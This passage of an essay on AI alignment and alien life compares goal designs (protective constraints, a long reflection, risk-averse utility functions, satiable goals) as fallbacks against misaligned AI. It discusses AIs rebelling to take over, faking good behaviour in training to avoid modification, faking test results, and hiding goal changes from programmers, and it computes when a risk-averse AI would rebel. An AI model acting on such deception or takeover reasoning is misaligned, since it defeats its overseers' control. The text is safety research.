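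The floor's defenders say that an AI needs things like accuracy and honesty to achieve almost any goal. That defence doesn't work for a rule protecting alien animals, because an AI could achieve most goals without protecting them. Such a rule would need a moral defence, and people who rejected the moral view behind it would have less reason to accept the rule.

The main weakness is the wording. An AI with a use for the ocean world's metal would have a reason to interpret "living" and "destroy" narrowly, and it might leave the planet alone but take its sunlight. The rule also wouldn't cover the young planet unless it mentioned places where life could arise. Since nobody can prove that an asteroid is sterile, the rule would have to allow some chance of error.

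### Postponing expansion

Designers could instead have the AI delay any expansion it could not reverse until people had completed a *long reflection*, a period for working out their values before committing distant galaxies to them. In the meantime, the AI could run industry in the solar system and send out telescopes, or probes that cannot copy themselves. It would leave both planets alone, which would protect the young planet for now without anyone having to settle first whether lifeless worlds matter.

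The case for waiting is that present values are probably not the best people will ever have. Moret notes that it would have been a tragedy if a medieval civilization had imposed its values on the whole future through a superintelligence. Waiting 10,000 years would also reduce the reachable volume by only about two parts in a million, based on the earlier estimate for a million-year delay.

But the plan works only if nobody launches early, and an authority strong enough to stop every launch would itself be dangerous. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* treats preventing autocracy as a key way to keep humanity's options open. A long reflection that began by giving one government control of all spacecraft could close off more options than it preserved.

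The reflection could also go badly. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists the worry that human morality often comes from status games that amplify random parts of people's values. It also warns that power over future space colonies could corrupt people, or reveal what they were already like. People who expected to own the ocean world would be poor judges of whether to mine it. More time may therefore not be enough. This is a reason to work directly on what *AI things that are perhaps as important* calls wisdom, meaning careful moral reflection and philosophical caution.

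### Relying on human values

The simplest option is to align the AI with humans, add nothing about aliens, and trust people to care about them. The AI would spare the ocean world or the young planet if people would want that on reflection. Designers wouldn't have to specify anything extra, and people who disagree about aliens could still build the AI together. If humans later learned that some strange organism could suffer, the AI would take this into account without needing a new rule.

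As in Moret's analogy, the weakness is that beings whose wishes the AI does not extrapolate count only as far as the others care about them. Designers could reduce the danger by adding a constraint that the AI must spare living worlds. This would change little if reflection would lead people to spare those worlds anyway, but otherwise it might be all that protected the animals there. The constraint could do harm where people would have a good reason to break it, for example if they could save a civilization only by destroying a world of microbes.

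### A fallback if alignment fails

None of these designs helps if the AI ignores what its makers intended. But some misaligned AIs would be less harmful than others, and developers might be able to influence which kind they get. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Finnveden lists traits he would want a misaligned AI to have, and says aliens could be among those who benefit. He suggests that it should have no spite and get diminishing returns from resources, as an AI with a resource-satiable goal does. It could also have *porous values*, which distant civilizations could easily satisfy.

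A misaligned AI with local or easily satisfied goals might never send a probe to the ocean world. In Riché's model, this would preserve whatever other civilizations later did with the stars, though it might not save humans.

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Will MacAskill have worked out a version of this idea in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They want developers to train AIs to approximate the utility function

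$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ now stands for the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ for how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Suppose this AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and gets nothing if it fails. Since $u$ can never exceed 1, rebellion is worth at most 0.5. The AI also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $x$ dollars for cooperating. It will cooperate if

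$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

which requires a payment of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day at the discount rate Thornley and MacAskill assume. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe.

Once the AI had $10,000, every galaxy within reach would add less than $10^{-43}$ to its utility. But like other AIs with satiable goals, it might still occupy nearby stars to protect what it had. Thornley and MacAskill designed risk aversion to prevent rebellion, not expansion. Designers would probably also need to make a victorious AI dislike acting far away to keep it near Earth.

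Risk aversion also wouldn't stop an AI that was nearly certain of winning. If it put its chance of rebelling successfully at 99.9% and its chance of being paid at only 99%, it would rebel. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but expect weaker AIs to come first. People could pay those AIs to reveal that they were misaligned and to help align their successors.

*Strategic Moderation Goals* (2023) proposes a different fallback, making the AI dislike some harmless outcome that people don't care about. If it hated blue cubes, for example, opponents could presumably get concessions by threatening to make some, so the AI would be less likely to win everything. *Strategic Moderation Goals* suggests that this might save the closest alien civilizations. However, they would have to know that the AI hated blue cubes, and the ocean animals could not threaten anyone.

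### Why a fallback might be easier to train, and why it might not last

A reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* objected that if developers could make a superintelligence cautious about how it turns the universe into paperclips, they could presumably also make it not want paperclips. This objection is a serious problem for any fallback, but a limited trait could be easier to instil than human values.

Risk aversion is a much larger target, so developers could miss by a long way and still get a useful result. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that if $\alpha$ were 10,000 times smaller, the payment in the example would rise to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which is still affordable for a superintelligence's work. An AI that was too risk-averse, however, would rather steal $10 with near-certainty than cooperate for a less certain $394. Trainers can also reward risk aversion accurately, because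 they can calculate the right choice between two gambles but not what humanity would want on reflection.

Another reason is that training might leave part of a misaligned AI's goals open to influence. An AI that secretly wants paperclips would behave well in training to avoid modification, and so would one that wants paperclips but dislikes harming others. Stastny argues in *Plan B* (2025) that developers might therefore be able to push the AI from one goal toward the other. His early experiments with small language models suggest that training can make some failures less severe without removing them.

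The trait would then have to survive in very different circumstances. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* explains that developers have to train AIs in controlled settings and hope that the behavior carries over to uncontrolled ones. An AI that learned to be cautious with $100 might still be reckless with a galaxy. Finnveden similarly argues that fine-tuning, the extra training that adjusts a finished model, may produce a shallow fix that works only in situations developers can test. He suggests training several models under different conditions and using the one that tests best, but calls this a desperate measure because the models might fake the results.

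Developers will train AIs not to overthrow people, so if an AI does so anyway, part of its training has already failed. That makes it more likely that the fallback failed too.

A fallback could still be worth having because it need not be permanent. Riché suggests first training AIs toward the goals people would want a misaligned AI to have. Developers would replace these with better goals only once they had shown that the AI accepted correction. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes the simpler approach of giving AIs what they want when that takes few resources. This could reduce an AI's motive to seize power, but it wouldn't limit the AI's more demanding wishes.

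### The case for cosmic AI safety

*Cosmic AI safety* is safety work that also considers an AI's effects on civilizations and other powers beyond Earth. Its supporters argue that these effects could be a large part of humanity's total impact, and that AI matters especially because it could lock in a civilization's values for a very long time.

Regard for aliens could matter under several different pictures of the universe. An AI from Earth might meet other expanding civilizations, as in the grabby aliens model. A single quiet power might already surround us, and even a slight human influence on it could matter because its reach would be enormous. Evidential cooperation would link us to civilizations that no signal could reach. Hanson has suggested that humanity could affect others even after dying out, if expanding civilizations that had all observed Earth used it as a reference point for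 coordinating with one another.

Supporters also suspect bias. People tend to neglect what is distant in space and time, and safety researchers may care most about their own survival. The plan that is best for human survival is very unlikely to also be best for everyone else.

Supporters want more research on how to prepare AI systems for dealings with other civilizations. They also want people who work on familiar problems, such as preventing vast future suffering, to ask how the answers change if other civilizations are involved. They recommend humility, have no list of proven measures, and describe how to improve humanity's effect on others as an open question. Researchers could start with some of the proposals above, since developers can already measure how risk-averse their models are and how those models treat animals.

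One critic replied that humans will inevitably affect other civilizations but have no idea whether the effect will be good or bad. The response was that the considerations on each side are unlikely to balance exactly, and that future research might show which side is stronger. Another critic pointed out that a person can be too uncertain to give any definite probability without claiming an exact balance. This uncertainty is a strong objection to broad claims, such as that human survival would be good for aliens, but a much weaker objection to rules against destroying inhabited planets, because the harm those rules prevent is obvious.

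### Would a wider target put humans at risk?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns against a related kind of impartiality in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He criticises total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing and give humans no special weight. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than people from the same amount of energy, the theory implies that AIs should get the resources, even if humans died out. Hendrycks believes people with such views have a lot of influence at AI companies. He concedes that they may not want human extinction, but thinks some might accept a risk of it for a much happier universe.

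Hendrycks writes about AIs and doesn't mention aliens, but his argument applies to any goal that adds up the wellbeing of every species. An AI maximizing $U = H + wA$ could sacrifice humans to benefit aliens if it found enough of them, or if their feelings were intense enough. Sentientist CEV carries a similar risk if nonhuman minds far outnumber human ones. The argument barely applies to a rule against destroying living worlds, because an AI can leave the ocean animals alone without valuing them as much as people.

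As an alternative, Hendrycks recommends *eigenism*, a theory on which people should weight their concern for others by how closely connected they are. This fits the common view that parents may put their own children first. Readers objected that it could also excuse favouring one's own sex or nation. Applied to aliens, eigenism awkwardly implies that we would owe very little to the ocean animals, because we have almost no connection with them, and that a distant civilization reasoning the same way would owe very little to us.

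Humans may still have a legitimate claim to priority. They would build the AI and bear the risk if it went wrong, and most people think it is permissible to care more about those close to them. But favouring one's own children doesn't normally justify taking another family's home. A reasonable compromise would be for the AI to put humans first in what it provides, but to limit what it may take from others. The table shows how much humans would give up under each design, using the earlier example in which life is common.

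| Design | What humans would give up |
|---|---|
| Rely on human values | Nothing extra |
| Leave worlds with life their sunlight | Less than a trillionth of all starlight |
| Leave every star with life alone | A thousandth of all starlight |
| Also leave alone every star with a planet where life could arise | A tenth of all starlight |
| Wait 10,000 years | About two millionths of the reachable volume, and benefits to people alive now |
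| Name alien welfare as a goal | Anything from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on $w$ and on who is out there |
| Sentientist CEV | No fixed limit |
| Make AIs risk-averse | Small wages for AIs, and possibly some usefulness |

Regard for weaker beings might make humans safer. Van Belle suggests that a superintelligence could treat lesser species well because it hopes its own, more powerful successors will treat it the same way. An AI that learned to protect any creature weaker than itself would have a reason to protect people, who would be among the weakest it dealt with. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that concern for aliens must make humans worse off.

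### Other objections

Adding regard for aliens to an AI's goals could also make alignment harder. This is a strong objection to sentientist CEV, which would require the AI to model the wishes of creatures nobody has met. A constraint on how the AI treats living worlds adds much less difficulty, though somebody still has to define life and test whether the AI applies the definition. If time is short, it makes sense to work first on getting an AI to follow any goal reliably, because none of these designs protects aliens if the AI doesn't follow the goals it is given.

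Thinking about distant superintelligences could also expose an AI to manipulation. To predict a hostile one, the AI might model it in so much detail that the model began to influence the AI. For example, the AI might conclude that the other mind would do something terrible unless the AI changed its own goals and hid the change from its programmers. It might also believe that it was living in a simulation run by that mind. A detailed enough model of an alien society could also contain beings that suffer. Early AIs have no known need to think about such minds, so the proposed precaution is to build them not to think about aliens at all.

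Christiano found the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence unconvincing, and feared that raising such strange concerns would lead researchers to dismiss more serious ones. Yudkowsky replied that the risk was greatest for a powerful AI whose preferences kept it from using all its abilities, because the hostile mind it simulated would have no such limits. Whoever is right, the worry is a reason for caution about cosmic norms and evidential cooperation, which require an AI to reason about powerful minds elsewhere. It hardly affects a rule about living worlds, because a probe can follow that rule by recognising life, such as animals in an ocean, without guessing what a distant superintelligence is thinking.

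Finally, there may be no aliens to benefit from this work. But even Sandberg and colleagues' most pessimistic estimate leaves a 15% chance that another civilization exists in the observable universe, and simpler life could be more common. Some of the work would also be useful without aliens. A model trained to consider any being that can suffer could help animals on Earth and any digital minds that people create, and risk aversion could stop an AI from rebelling against humans. Training that only kept a misaligned AI near Earth would have no such benefit.
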